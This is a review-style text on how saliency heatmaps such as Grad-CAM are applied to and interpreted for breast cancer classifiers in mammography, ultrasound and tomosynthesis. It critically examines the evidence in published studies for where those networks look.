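Some newer classifiers are vision transformers, which use a step called self-attention instead of sliding filters across the image. Cantone, Marrocco and colleagues (2023) tested 14 of them and 19 CNNs on mammograms in *Convolutional Networks and Transformers for Mammography Classification*. The basic design, ViT, cuts the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. It also adds a class token, which doesn't represent any particular patch. In every layer, self-attention updates each token with a weighted mixture of information from all the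 tokens. After the last layer, the network computes its scores from the class token.

Grad-CAM still works if the software puts the patch tokens back in their original places. A 224 × 224 pixel image gives 14 × 14 tokens. The first number in every token forms one 14 × 14 map, the second number forms another, and the two Grad-CAM formulas apply as before. Programmers take the tokens from a point before the last self-attention step. After the last layer, only the class token affects the scores, so every gradient for the patch tokens is zero and the heatmap would be blank.

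The alternative is to display the attention weights, which specify how much each token contributed to each mixture. Attention rollout multiplies the weights through all the layers to estimate how much of each patch reached the class token. Like Eigen-CAM, it uses no class score, so it produces the same heatmap for "malignant" and "benign". Other methods multiply the attention weights by gradients to make them specific to a class.

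Swin, another transformer, is closer to a CNN. It restricts self-attention to small windows and merges neighbouring patches between stages, so the grid shrinks with each merge. Grad-CAM can use the last grid almost as it would use a CNN's final feature maps.

The position of a red cell is weaker evidence of where the model found its information in a ViT than in a CNN. A CNN's filters combine neighbouring values, so a cell in a late feature map draws mostly on the area around it. A ViT token can take in information from the opposite side of the breast in the first layer. By the layer Grad-CAM uses, a token that started as a patch of skin may hold information about a mass several centimetres away.

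## Heatmaps in mammography

In papers on mammogram classifiers, heatmaps usually appear in a figure with a few examples, meant to show that a correct prediction was based on the lesion. Some researchers have also used heatmaps to examine errors, compare networks, or find out how a classifier tells one type of cancer from another.

### Illustrating correct predictions

Suh, Jung and Cho (2020) give an early example in *Automated Breast Cancer Detection in Digital Mammograms of Various Densities*. They trained two CNNs, DenseNet-169 and EfficientNet-B5, on mammograms from 1,501 women at a South Korean hospital. Three quarters of the breasts were in density category C or D. On a test set of 301 breasts, 54 of them with cancer, both networks reached an AUC of about 0.95. DenseNet-169 had a higher AUC in almost entirely fatty breasts (0.984) than in extremely dense ones (0.902).

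Suh and colleagues saw heat at the border between the tumour and the surrounding tissue. The heat appeared more often on masses and calcifications than on architectural distortion or asymmetry, and it spread beyond the tumour's edge. They took the spread as a sign that the surrounding tissue mattered to the classifier. The paper includes examples for each network, but it doesn't report how many heatmaps were examined or who read them.

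A simpler possible explanation for the spread is the heatmap's coarse resolution. DenseNet-169 shrinks an image 32-fold along each side, so Grad-CAM at its last layer would give 28 × 20 cells for the two views together. If the original pixels were 0.07 mm wide, each cell would span more than a centimetre. A cell on the edge of a tumour would then cover tissue both inside and outside the tumour, regardless of which tissue the network used.

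The heatmaps' tendency to highlight masses and calcifications is also hard to interpret without a count of each type of finding. If most of the 54 cancers were masses, most of the heat would fall on masses. Suh and colleagues attribute this tendency to the input, which combined two views of one breast and left out the other, so the networks could not compare left with right. Their observations cover only two networks from 2020 and images from a single machine, so they are weak evidence about current classifiers.

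In *Grad-CAM Enabled Breast Cancer Classification with a 3D Inception-ResNet V2*, Talaat, Gamel and colleagues (2024) trained a modified Inception-ResNet V2, a deep CNN, on scanned film mammograms from DDSM and CBIS-DDSM, and reported an accuracy of 98.53% and an AUC of 0.993. They then computed Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM heatmaps and concluded that the highlighted regions agreed with radiologists' annotations. In their view, this agreement ensures that the network relies on medically relevant features rather than spurious correlations.

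The evidence for this agreement is visual inspection. The paper shows examples of malignant, benign and normal images, but does not report how many heatmaps were inspected or who inspected them. CBIS-DDSM includes a mask for each lesion, so Talaat and colleagues could have measured the overlap between the heatmaps and the lesions.

The images Talaat and colleagues used also made agreement easy. Images with lesions were cropped around them, so almost any highlighted area would fall on the lesion. In benign cases, the heatmap often highlighted dense tissue rather than a particular mass, and they count this as agreement too, because dense tissue can mimic benign findings. If highlighting a lesion and highlighting tissue away from it both count as agreement, no heatmap could have counted against the classifier.

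The accuracy should also be treated with caution. The researchers cropped each lesion three times, and their published procedure lists augmentation (making altered copies of images) before the split into training and test sets, so crops of the same lesion could have ended up in both. The images without lesions came from a different collection and were processed differently. The network could have used these differences, rather than the lesions, to classify the images, and a red area over a lesion would not reveal this.

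### Examining errors

*Deep-learning based adaptive fusion of CC and MLO views* (Surulimani Ramaraj, Rajaguru and colleagues, 2026) presents MammoFusion-Net, a network that processes the two views in separate branches and then merges them. The network reached 92.1% accuracy and an AUC of 0.90 on 2,410 images from VinDr-Mammo, and 95.6% and 0.96 on 150 images from INbreast. The paper shows heatmaps for a successful case and a failure side by side. In the successful case, the heat lies on or near the annotated lesion, while in the failure it is diffuse and partly on neighbouring tissue.

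Two selected cases cannot establish that diffuse heat is a useful warning sign of an incorrect prediction. Testing this would also require counting diffuse heatmaps among the correct predictions. If 40% of those were diffuse, a radiologist who distrusted every diffuse heatmap would reject 40% of the correct predictions.

Mendes, Mota and colleagues (2026), in *AI calls the bluff*, show more of their errors. They studied triple-negative cancers, which lack the three receptors that doctors use to choose targeted treatment. These cancers are aggressive but can look like harmless round masses on a mammogram. The researchers trained a small CNN with four convolutional layers to distinguish them from benign lesions, using 566 mammograms from the British OPTIMAM collection that were cropped to the lesion. On 114 test images, the CNN reached an AUC of 0.984 and missed 3 of 52 cancers. An experienced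 radiologist who classified the same images found about 71% of the cancers.

The paper shows 12 heatmaps: six cancers that the network classified correctly, all three that it missed, and three of its five false alarms. The radiologist judged the mammograms, but Mendes and colleagues do not report who read the heatmaps. The radiologist had recognised two of the three missed cancers with full confidence. The heatmaps of the missed cancers showed no consistent pattern, and Mendes and colleagues conclude that the network found no meaningful information in those cancers.

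Grad-CAM's own arithmetic could also produce a scattered heatmap. The network has a single output, which rises for triple-negative cancer and falls for a benign lesion, so the ReLU removes all the evidence for "benign". When the network misses a cancer, little other evidence may remain, and the rescaled heatmap can look scattered even if one smooth margin decided the score. A counterfactual heatmap would show that margin.

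Ariyametkul and Paing looked at lesions that a detector had missed. They trained three versions of YOLO (You Only Look Once), a family of networks that predict all their bounding boxes in one pass, on 1,720 images of masses from INbreast and MIAS. The two collections hold only 732 mammograms, so the 1,720 images must include several versions of some of them. On 34 test images, the best network, YOLO11, reached a mean average precision of 0.935 out of 1, a measure that combines the share of lesions found with the share of boxes that are right.

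In a few poor-quality images, YOLO11 drew no box and the heatmaps highlighted nothing. After the researchers enhanced the contrast, the detector found the lesion in half of these images, although enhancing every image slightly lowered its overall performance. The heatmaps contributed little to this practical result, because the researchers could already identify the problem images from the missing boxes, and a blank heatmap doesn't explain why a box is missing.

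A heatmap method that ignores the class can still highlight regions in such cases. Ariyametkul and Paing describe earlier work in which Prinzi and colleagues applied Eigen-CAM to YOLOv5. Eigen-CAM highlighted suspicious regions even when the detector was wrong, but it also highlighted more of the normal tissue. Such a heatmap may help a radiologist search the image again, but it cannot explain why the detector missed a lesion.

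### Comparing networks and heatmap methods

Banyal and Kumar (2026), in *An attention-based transfer learning framework for breast cancer classification in mammography*, compared MobileNetV2, a small CNN designed for phones, with ResNet-50. They added a step to both networks that strengthens some feature maps and weakens others. In cross-validation, MobileNetV2 reached 99.1% accuracy on DDSM, 93.5% on INbreast and 92.4% on MIAS, while ResNet-50 reached 100%, 88.9% and 71.6%. The paper shows one example heatmap for each network and does not say who, if anyone, assessed them. These two examples cannot explain why ResNet-50 scored about 21 points lower than MobileNetV2 on MIAS.

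The scores are doubtful. Another table in the same paper lists MobileNetV2's score on MIAS as 67.6% instead of 92.4%. The paper's INbreast set has 7,632 images, while the original collection has 410. Unless the researchers kept all versions of each mammogram on the same side of every split, they tested their networks on near copies of the training images.

Changing the input can reveal more about a set of networks than a few heatmaps can. In *Clinically Robust Deep Learning for Contrast-Enhanced Mammography*, Fusco, Granata and colleagues (2026) trained 11 networks on 1,120 cases of contrast-enhanced mammography, in which an injected iodine dye makes areas with a rich blood supply stand out. They trained each network once on the original images and once on images with everything outside the breast removed. Removing the background raised the AUC of every network by 0.06 to 0.21, so the background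 had evidently interfered with learning. The best network, ResNet-50, reached 0.931.

Balve and Hendrix compared three heatmap methods on the same network, a CNN that classified crops from MIAS as normal, benign or malignant. Its average accuracy on 48 test images was 77%, while always answering "normal" would have scored 65%. It recognised only 48% of the malignant lesions. Balve and Hendrix judged the heatmaps themselves and acknowledge that this may have biased the result.

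Balve and Hendrix compared the methods most closely on one benign and one malignant lesion. LIME covered only parts of the lesions, Kernel SHAP picked out edges, and Grad-CAM matched the lesions' shapes best. They also showed heatmaps for a larger set of images, grouped by predicted class. Grad-CAM produced round or oval shapes for benign predictions, mostly irregular shapes for malignant predictions, and no distinct pattern for normal ones. They take this as a sign that the network had learned characteristic tumour shapes.

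This could also mean that the heatmaps copy the image. The network has only three convolutional layers, and the last produces a fairly fine grid of 53 × 53 cells. Feature maps this close to the input tend to follow brightness and edges, so the heatmap can trace the outline of any bright lump. Benign masses tend to be round and malignant ones irregular, so the outlines would differ even if the network did not use shape. The network also misses half the cancers, which makes such convincing heatmaps odd.

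Ariyametkul and Paing compared seven heatmap methods on YOLO11, first by eye and then against lesion outlines. Their main score is the share of the lesion covered by the heatmap's brightest pixels. HiResCAM averaged 0.49, EigenGrad-CAM 0.45 and LayerCAM 0.43. The paper's overview table lists about 0.75 for these three and 0.14 for Grad-CAM, but the 0.75 figures are each method's best result on a single image, so comparing them with an average would exaggerate the difference.

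The ranking fits how a detector works. The score of a YOLO box depends mainly on feature values near that box, so the gradients are large there and close to zero elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages the gradients across the image, which loses that difference and can put colour far from the box, while HiResCAM, LayerCAM and EigenGrad-CAM keep the colour near it. Their better overlap may therefore largely reflect the location of the box, which the radiologist can already see.

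### Predicting the type of cancer

Heatmaps could be more informative when radiologists don't know what to look for. The molecular subtype of a cancer depends on which receptors its cells carry and how fast the cells divide, and pathologists normally determine it from a tissue sample. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting molecular subtype in breast cancer using deep learning on mammography images*, tried to predict it from 762 mammograms of 390 patients in Beijing, using DenseNet121 with added attention steps. The model's best test AUC was 0.76 for separating luminal cancers, which respond to hormones, from the rest. It was 0.67 for triple-negative cancers and 0.66 for cancers with an excess of HER2, a growth receptor.

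In selected, correctly classified cases of triple-negative cancer, the heat lay mostly around the edge of the tumour, while in luminal cancers it was closer to the centre. Luo and colleagues suggest that the edge may contain traces of immune activity that people cannot see, and they call for tissue studies to check this. They do not say who examined the heatmaps.

The classifier is too inaccurate to support many conclusions about biology. In its separate test for triple-negative cancer, it detected only 30% of these tumours on average, so a figure showing only correctly classified cases leaves out most of them. Some correct classifications will also be lucky guesses, and their heatmaps look no different from the rest. Fusco and colleagues had even less success with the luminal A and B subtypes. Their best network, retrained on a small group of these cancers, did little better than chance.

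Luo and colleagues' comparison of crops is better evidence that the surrounding tissue matters. They tried borders of different widths around the tumour, and the classifier did best with 100 pixels. This measures how performance changes when the network receives more of the surroundings, but it does not isolate their effect, because a wider border also makes the tumour smaller once software resizes the crop to 224 × 224 pixels.

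Mendes and colleagues report a similar pattern from a much stronger classifier. In the three triple-negative masses they show, the heat lies on the surrounding tissue and not on the mass. In three cases with calcifications, it lies on the calcifications. They argue that an invasive cancer changes the tissue around it even when the mass looks harmless. That is medically reasonable, but their network gives each position in its last feature maps separate weights, and in such networks Grad-CAM's averaging can colour the wrong places. Replacing the tissue around each mass with tissue from a benign case and checking whether the score changes would test their explanation directly.

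### Small images, calcifications and two views

MammoFusion-Net receives each view at 256 × 256 pixels, so it can lose small calcifications, much as a network with a 224-pixel input does. Its last feature maps are 32 × 32 cells, compared with 7 × 7 in ResNet-50, but the finer grid does not recover detail lost at the input resolution.

Surulimani Ramaraj and colleagues accept that shrinking the images may hide very small lesions, but argue that patterns such as tissue density and asymmetry largely survive. This is plausible for density, but their network receives an image of only one breast at a time, so it cannot compare the two sides.

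Crops can preserve calcifications. Talaat and colleagues reduced crops of 598 × 598 pixels to 299 × 299. If the film scans had 0.05 mm pixels, a half-millimetre calcification would still be five pixels wide after this reduction. However, the standard version of their network ends in an 8 × 8 grid, and each cell would cover almost 4 mm, too coarse to single out one calcification.

When a model uses two views, readers also need to know how much each view contributed. Suh and colleagues placed the CC and MLO views side by side in a single image, so both share one heatmap and one colour scale. If the highest value is 2.0 in the CC view and 0.2 in the MLO view, the MLO view stays pale, which shows that it contributed little. If the heatmaps were rescaled separately, both views would have a red area despite this difference.

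MammoFusion-Net instead multiplies each branch's feature maps by learned values between 0 and 1 and adds the two sets position by position. If the CC branch contributes 3 at some position and the MLO branch contributes 1, the merged map holds 4, and a heatmap computed from it cannot show how much came from each view. The machine also compresses the breast in a different direction for each view, so the same position in the two maps usually corresponds to different tissue, and the merged heatmap can mark the wrong place when laid over either mammogram. A proper heatmap for each view requires the feature maps from before the addition.

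Luo and colleagues treated the CC and MLO views as unrelated images and made a separate prediction for each. In HER2-positive cancers, the heatmaps highlighted different areas in the two views. They suggest that these tumours are unusually varied inside. But the classifier's AUC was only 0.66, so it may have relied on different accidental features in each view.

### Selected examples

| Study | Test set | Heatmaps examined | Who judged them |
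|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 301 breasts | Examples, number not given | Not stated |
| Talaat and colleagues | 10% of the images | Examples, number not given | Not stated |
| Balve and Hendrix | 48 crops | Two in detail, others by class | The researchers |
| Ariyametkul and Paing | 34 images | Examples by eye, then overlap scores | Not stated |
| Luo and colleagues | 78 patients | Selected correct cases | Not stated |
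| Surulimani Ramaraj and colleagues | 30% of the images | Selected cases, including a failure | Not stated |
| Mendes and colleagues | 114 crops | 12 | Not stated |
| Banyal and Kumar | Five-fold cross-validation | One example per network | Not stated |

A selected heatmap can show that something happens at least once. If its hottest point is on a scanner label, developers have good reason to cover the label and check the score again. But a selected heatmap with the heat in the right place isn't enough for reassurance, because it doesn't show how often that happens.

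Six heatmaps picked for their clarity do not show how often the heat falls on the lesion. If it did so in only 30% of the 54 cancers in the test set of Suh and colleagues, there would still be 16 good heatmaps, more than enough to fill a figure. Six hits from six cancers drawn at random would suggest a higher rate, because that would happen less than once in a thousand draws if the true rate were 30%, and only about once in twenty if it were 60%.

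Showing only correct predictions narrows the selection further, since heatmaps may well be less accurate when the classifier is wrong. Mendes and colleagues deserve credit for printing every cancer their network missed. Viewers who already know where the tumour is will also readily accept a broad red area beside it as a hit. A radiologist would avoid this bias by marking the hottest area on a random set of heatmaps before seeing the lesion outlines.

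## Heatmaps in breast ultrasound

In breast ultrasound, the operator has usually found the lesion and chosen a frame that shows it before a CNN receives the image. A heatmap that highlights the lesion is therefore weaker evidence that the network can locate lesions than it would be on a whole mammogram, where no one has selected the region beforehand.

### What the frame contains

Shen, Shamout and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence system reduces false-positive findings in the interpretation of breast ultrasound*, describe a system built at New York University from 288,767 examinations. Examinations had about 19 images on average, and some covered only a single lesion. The images did not show the whole breast, so some women with cancer had no image of their tumour, and a heatmap could not mark it.

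The same lesion can also look quite different from one frame to the next. The view changes with the probe's position, and the probe's pressure deforms the breast (Habib, Kiryati and colleagues, 2020, *Automatic Breast Lesion Classification by Joint Neural Analysis of Mammography and Ultrasound*). Two heatmaps of one lesion may differ for these reasons alone.

Many researchers crop the ultrasound frame around the lesion. AlZoubi, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of breast lesions in ultrasound images using deep convolutional neural networks*, had radiologists outline each lesion, then fitted a rectangle around the outline and enlarged it by about 8%. An oval lesion fills roughly 60% of such a crop, so a random point would hit it about 60% of the time, compared with 1% of the time for a lesion that fills 1% of a whole mammogram. Nine random hits in a row on the ultrasound crops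 would be about as unlikely as one on the mammogram. A heatmap's hits on these crops are even weaker evidence than this comparison suggests, because the lesion sits in the middle and a method that always coloured the centre would hit nearly every time.

Heat outside the lesion is harder to judge in an ultrasound image than in a mammogram. Radiologists look for a bright band below a cyst and a shadow below some cancers, so heat there can mark a useful diagnostic sign even though it is outside the lesion outline. But ribs and poor contact between the probe and skin also cause shadows, and a network could learn to rely on those.

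Text and measuring marks have no diagnostic value of their own. If operators measure masses but have nothing to measure in a normal breast, a CNN can separate images with masses from normal ones by detecting the marks. Shen and colleagues cropped away the border of each image, which usually holds text about the patient and the machine settings, but this does not remove marks drawn across the tissue.

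### Seven networks and two radiologists

The 2023 study by AlZoubi and colleagues is unusual because radiologists explained their own diagnoses and then commented on the heatmaps. The researchers took six well-known CNNs pretrained on everyday photographs and retrained them on ultrasound images. They also trained BONet, a small network designed by an automatic search. Of 1,152 images not used in training, the seven networks each classified 81% to 83% correctly.

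Three experienced radiologists also each classified 330 of these images as benign or malignant from the image alone. The radiologists were right in 78% to 83% of cases and the networks in 81% to 84%. All three radiologists agreed on only 64% of the images, so a radiologist's judgment is a rather loose standard here.

Two of the three then looked at EGrad-CAM and Ablation-CAM heatmaps from all seven networks for four lesions, 56 heatmaps in all. Every network had classified the same two lesions correctly and the other two wrongly.

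The first lesion was a benign cyst that every network classified correctly. Both radiologists recognised the cyst's black, echo-free interior in GoogLeNet's heatmaps and the bright band behind the cyst in BONet's. The second radiologist struggled to link the highlighted areas in several other networks' heatmaps to any medical sign.

The second lesion was a cancer, and all the models again classified it correctly. Both radiologists thought the heatmaps from VGG19, SqueezeNet and BONet captured its irregular edge, and the second radiologist considered BONet's the best. The first noted that GoogLeNet's heatmap highlighted the dark interior more.

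All seven networks misclassified the third lesion, which was benign, as malignant. Both radiologists found the error understandable because the lesion had almost every sign of cancer. The first radiologist saw one sign that it was benign, a thin smooth lining along its top. Heatmaps show only location, and the radiologists disagreed about what was at the highlighted locations. The first said the heat from VGG19 and BONet lay on tiny calcifications, while the second thought most of the networks had confused fibrous tissue with calcification.

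The fourth lesion was a cancer that all seven networks classified as benign. The first radiologist saw that the SqueezeNet and ResNet-101 heatmaps highlighted several signs of malignancy, and could not tell why the networks had still classified the lesion as benign. The second radiologist thought the lesion was benign and attributed the networks' error to malignant features, such as the uneven echo pattern highlighted in the GoogLeNet and DenseNet heatmaps. Unless the published comment contains a mistake, this experienced radiologist found a convincing explanation in the heatmaps for a prediction of malignancy that none of the networks had made.

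This is only one comment on one lesion, but it is a good reason not to treat a radiologist's approval as a test of faithfulness. Both radiologists also preferred Ablation-CAM to EGrad-CAM, but that shows only which heatmaps looked better to them.

AlZoubi and colleagues also counted the feature maps with zero entropy, which have the same value everywhere. In the last layer of VGG19, these made up 20% to 48% of the maps, depending on the lesion, while BONet had almost none. They suggest that many patterns learned from photographs are useless for ultrasound, but that can't be the whole explanation, because DenseNet had also learned from photographs and had no such maps.

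### Scoring heat against lesion descriptors

In their 2024 framework, AlZoubi and colleagues evaluated heatmaps with numerical scores rather than comments. They used 798 of 1,298 images to train two networks, based on VGG19 and GoogLeNet, and scored the heatmaps on the other 500, which showed 300 benign and 200 malignant lesions. VGG19 classified 86.8% of these lesions correctly and GoogLeNet 84.0%. A radiologist had labelled each lesion's shape, margin and echo pattern and marked every calcification.

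The scoring works as follows:

1. Classify the image and compute a heatmap for the predicted class, with values from 0 to 1.
2. Select the region that belongs to a descriptor. For calcifications, this is a window of 3 × 3 pixels around each mark. For echo pattern, it is the whole lesion. For both shape and margin, it is a narrow ribbon along the lesion outline.
3. Calculate the share of the region's pixels with a heatmap value of at least 0.5.
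4. Average this share over all images with the same outcome, such as all correctly classified cancers.
5. Turn the average into a label: "no" contribution at 0, "very low" up to 0.2, "low" up to 0.35, "medium" below 0.5 and "high" from 0.5.

If 38 of a lesion's 100 calcification pixels reach 0.5, for example, the lesion scores 0.38. The researchers chose the cut-offs by trial. For correctly classified lesions, Ablation-CAM gave these averages:

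| Region and descriptor | VGG19, benign | VGG19, malignant | GoogLeNet, benign | GoogLeNet, malignant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calcifications | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Whole lesion, uniform echo pattern | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Whole lesion, non-uniform echo pattern | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Ribbon, regular shape | 0.12 | No cases | 0.16 | No cases |
| Ribbon, irregular shape | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
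| Ribbon, circumscribed margin | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Ribbon, margin not circumscribed | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

EGrad-CAM gave lower values than Ablation-CAM for the same networks and images. For calcifications, its averages were 0.00 in benign lesions and 0.20 in malignant lesions with VGG19, and 0.32 and 0.71 with GoogLeNet. Ablation-CAM's 0.38 is classed as a "medium" contribution and EGrad-CAM's 0.20 as "very low", so the label depends on both the heatmap method and the network.

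AlZoubi and colleagues conclude that both networks use calcifications to recognise cancer, and that shape and margin contribute little. The calcification result is more interesting because both methods gave higher values for malignant lesions in both networks. But only 76 of the 500 images contained calcifications, and only seven of those showed benign lesions. Ablation-CAM also gave GoogLeNet a perfect average of 1.00 for calcifications in benign lesions that the network misclassified as malignant, but that average includes at most six images.

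Location may also explain part of the result. Calcifications lie inside the lesion, and GoogLeNet's heat was concentrated near the centre for both benign and malignant lesions. Its final grid is 7 × 7, so each cell covers 32 × 32 input pixels, and a 3 × 3 pixel window covers less than a hundredth of a cell. The score therefore mostly measures the heat of the surrounding area. Comparing the marked calcifications with random points equally far from the lesion's centre would show whether the calcifications themselves add any heat.

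For echo pattern, the score is the share of the lesion that is hot on the heatmap. It doesn't show whether the network responded to the evenness of the echoes, their brightness or something else inside the lesion. GoogLeNet's nearly identical values for uniform and non-uniform lesions don't show this either.

The ribbon scores cannot separate shape from margin, because both descriptors use the same pixels. All 200 malignant lesions had an irregular shape and 195 had a margin that was not circumscribed, so the two rows also describe nearly the same images, and their numbers match as expected. Heat on the ribbon could equally reflect the sharpness of the margin, the shape of the outline, the contrast between the lesion and its surroundings, or a measuring mark. A direct test would blur a sharp margin without changing the lesion's shape and measure the effect on the score.

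A low ribbon score is just as ambiguous. Suppose a network classifies a lesion as malignant because of one spiculated stretch that takes up 15% of the outline. If the heatmap highlights only that stretch, the lesion scores 0.15 and the framework labels the margin's contribution "very low", even though the classification depended on the margin.

AlZoubi and colleagues ran one test that involved the networks' scores. They kept the hottest 80% of each heatmap, multiplied the image by what remained, and classified the result. Confidence fell by 29% to 38% on average, and neither Ablation-CAM nor EGrad-CAM did clearly better. It is hard to say whether these falls are large without the same test on random heatmaps, especially because the multiplication also darkens the pixels it keeps.

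### Heat on irregular borders

The low ribbon scores seem to conflict with an earlier finding by Habib and colleagues, who also used GoogLeNet. Their heatmaps mainly highlighted the borders of malignant lesions, particularly where the borders were irregular. They took this as agreement with the way radiologists work.

Their main aim was to combine mammography and ultrasound. They collected matching images of 153 lesions with biopsy results, trained one GoogLeNet on crops from each modality, and fed the features from both into a third network that gave the final score. They tested each of 120 lesions after training on the other 119. The AUC was 0.89 for mammography alone, 0.88 for ultrasound alone and 0.94 for both.

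Four experienced radiologists rated the same 120 pairs of images on a scale of 0 to 10. The combined network's AUC was 0.942, higher than those of two radiologists (0.931 and 0.938) and lower than those of the other two (0.967 and 0.979). Habib and colleagues had tried eight versions of their method on these lesions and compared the best one with the radiologists, which makes the network look slightly better than it is.

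This comparison concerns only the scores, so it does not validate the heatmaps. The paper shows Grad-CAM heatmaps for only a few malignant lesions, all from the training set, and none for benign lesions. If the heat also lay on the borders of smooth benign masses, the network might simply be responding to edges. The researchers also say they applied Grad-CAM to their best GoogLeNet, which leaves it unclear whether the heatmaps explain the combined score of 0.942 or only the score from one modality.

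Later papers have nevertheless stated the claim more strongly. AlZoubi and colleagues (2024) cite the joint study as showing that decisions about malignant lesions depend mainly on their boundaries, although their own GoogLeNet results, from 500 images, suggest the opposite. *Explainable AI in breast cancer ultrasound imaging*, a review, again reports heat on irregular boundaries and illustrates it only with malignant images.

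### The New York University system

Grad-CAM starts from a finished score and works backwards. The system that Shen and colleagues built computes its heatmaps first and derives the score from them:

1. A ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, turns each image into 512 feature maps of 8 × 8 values.
2. Another layer combines these into two 8 × 8 heatmaps, one for benign and one for malignant findings, with every value between 0 and 1.
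3. The system averages a fixed share of the highest values in each heatmap, which gives the image a benign score and a malignant score.
4. It assigns each image a weight and takes the weighted average over all images of the breast.

If two images have malignancy scores of 0.9 and 0.2 and weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the breast's score is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725. The training labels came from pathology reports and gave only each breast's diagnosis, with no lesion outlines. A penalty during training kept the heatmaps low wherever high values did not improve the predictions.

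The built-in heatmaps have two advantages over Grad-CAM. Their values have a fixed scale, so a pale malignant heatmap means a low score for that image. The network also calculates the image's score from the highest cells, whereas Grad-CAM has to estimate which regions mattered. However, a cell's value does not explain what in its patch of the image looked malignant. The heatmap also leaves out the image's weight, so an image with a vivid heatmap may have had little effect on the prediction. Finally, the published system averages the predictions of three such networks, so a heatmap from one of them explains only part of the result.

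The system reached an AUC of 0.976 on 44,755 test examinations and 0.927 on the BUSI dataset, which was not used to train it. In a comparison on 663 examinations, its AUC was 0.962, while ten radiologists averaged 0.924. The radiologists did not see the heatmaps, so these results do not show whether heatmaps would help radiologists.

For the heatmaps themselves, Shen and colleagues offer a review of six examinations from that comparison:

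| Finding | Biopsy result | Radiologists who were right | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular dark mass, 1.5 cm | Cancer | 10 of 10 | Right |
| Irregular dark mass, 1.5 cm | Cancer | 10 of 10 | Right |
| Partly cystic nodule, 7 mm | Cancer | 3 of 10 | Wrong |
| Mass near the skin, 7 mm | Fat necrosis (benign) | 1 of 10 | Wrong |
| Ill-defined area, 7 mm | Fibrous and fatty tissue (benign) | 0 of 10 | Right |
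| Lobulated solid nodule, 9 mm | Fibroadenoma (benign) | 0 of 10 | Right |

An explanation would be most valuable for the last two lesions, which the system correctly classified as benign although all ten radiologists recommended a biopsy. Before cancelling the biopsy, a radiologist would want to know what outweighed the suspicious appearance. The benign heatmap shows where the system located a benign finding, but not which feature made it look benign.

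Shen and colleagues consider the heatmap locations appropriate in the cases where the system correctly disagreed with most of the radiologists. In another of the six examinations, both the system and most of the radiologists missed a cancer. Shen and colleagues found no clear pattern across the six and call for a systematic study, which is a fair reading of such a small sample.

### Recent classifiers on public images

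Most ultrasound papers do not examine their heatmaps closely. *Explainable machine learning for breast cancer diagnosis from mammography and ultrasound images* (Gurmessa and Jimma, 2024) reviewed 14 studies, nine of them on ultrasound. Half of the 14 used heatmaps, and only one of the 14 measured people's confidence in the system. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Oncological Ultrasound Image Analysis* (Wyatt, van Karnenbeek and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 17 studies of various cancers and found that researchers rarely evaluated explanations with clinicians. Papers from 2025 and 2026 report higher accuracy but offer no better support for their claims about heatmaps.

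In *Explainability in Breast Cancer Detection*, Ahmad, Amelio and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on BUSI to separate normal, benign and malignant images. With hand-traced lesion masks laid over the images, the network classified 98.7% of 156 test images correctly. Without the masks, accuracy fell to 80.1%, and the network found only 69% of the malignant lesions. The researchers attribute the difference to shadows, speckle and other distractions that the masks suppress.

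A simpler reason is that the mask reveals much of the answer. A normal image has no lesion to trace, so having a mask distinguishes the other images from normal ones, and the mask's outline shows the lesion's shape. The 98.7% is not a realistic estimate for a new patient, for whom nobody has traced a lesion yet. Heat on the lesion is also to be expected when the input already highlights it. The heatmaps from the original images are more informative, but Ahmad and colleagues judged both sets by eye.

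*An Explainable AI-Based Transfer Learning Method for Breast Cancer Prediction* (2026) reports 99% accuracy on BUSI with EfficientNet-B0, a small CNN, and also overlays the masks on the images. One passage describes the overlay as a step before the split into training and test images, while another describes it as applied only to the training images. The printed formula for the overlay is I · M + I · (1 − M), where I is the image and M the mask, which simplifies to I and so, as written, leaves the image unchanged. Readers cannot tell from these descriptions what input the network received.

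The same paper reports that its heatmaps consistently matched the areas radiologists had indicated, but also that the researchers did not measure location or assess the heatmaps with clinicians. It also reports that heat was dispersed in misclassified images. The test set had 117 images (15% of 780), so at 99% accuracy only one or two can have been misclassified.

In *Explainable AI-enabled hybrid deep learning architecture for breast cancer detection*, Zou and Miao (2025) combined VGG16, DenseNet121 and Xception into one classifier. Its accuracy was 97.1%, compared with 82% to 84% for the three networks separately. The public dataset they used has 8,116 images, including rotated and sharpened copies, and they do not report keeping copies of the same image together when splitting the data into training and test sets.

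Zou and Miao base their case for the heatmaps on ten Grad-CAM++ examples, five benign and five malignant. Red areas appear in the malignant examples and rarely in the benign ones, and they suggest that this helps clinicians recognise each type. But the score printed beside each heatmap already gives the classification. They also explain blue inconsistently, saying that it means little or no influence but also that it highlights the critical region of a benign lesion.

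*Enhanced breast cancer diagnosis using modified InceptionNet-V3* reads the most medical meaning into the heatmap colours. Its heatmaps show faint, scattered heat in normal images, moderate heat over benign lesions, and strong heat in the centre and periphery of malignant ones. The paper interprets the scattered heat as confirmation that nothing suspicious is present, and the moderate heat as a sign that the network relies on shape, margin and internal echoes. However, heat spread over a whole lesion cannot show whether the network uses any of these features.

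## Heatmaps in digital breast tomosynthesis and CT

A mammogram or an ultrasound frame is a single image, so one heatmap covers it. A DBT view is a stack of 50 to 100 slices, and a lesion usually appears in only a few neighbouring ones. A heatmap for a stack can therefore mark the right position within a slice but the wrong depth, and someone has to choose which part of it to display.

### Three ways to show heat in a volume

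The simplest way to apply Grad-CAM to a tomosynthesis or CT stack is to compute a heatmap for each slice separately, which works with any ordinary CNN. However, if a lesion spans six slices of a 60-slice stack and the software rescales each heatmap to its own maximum, the 54 slices without the lesion will each have a red area too. Using a single colour scale for the whole stack avoids this, although the reader still has to scroll through 60 heatmaps.

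Software can also project the heatmap onto one flat image. Taking the highest value at each position keeps a hot spot at full strength but loses its depth, so heat from dense tissue near the skin can appear next to heat from a tumour several centimetres deeper. More slices also mean more chances of a stray high value. Averaging over the slices suppresses both stray values and lesions. For example, a value of 0.9 in six slices and zero in the other 54 averages 0.09.

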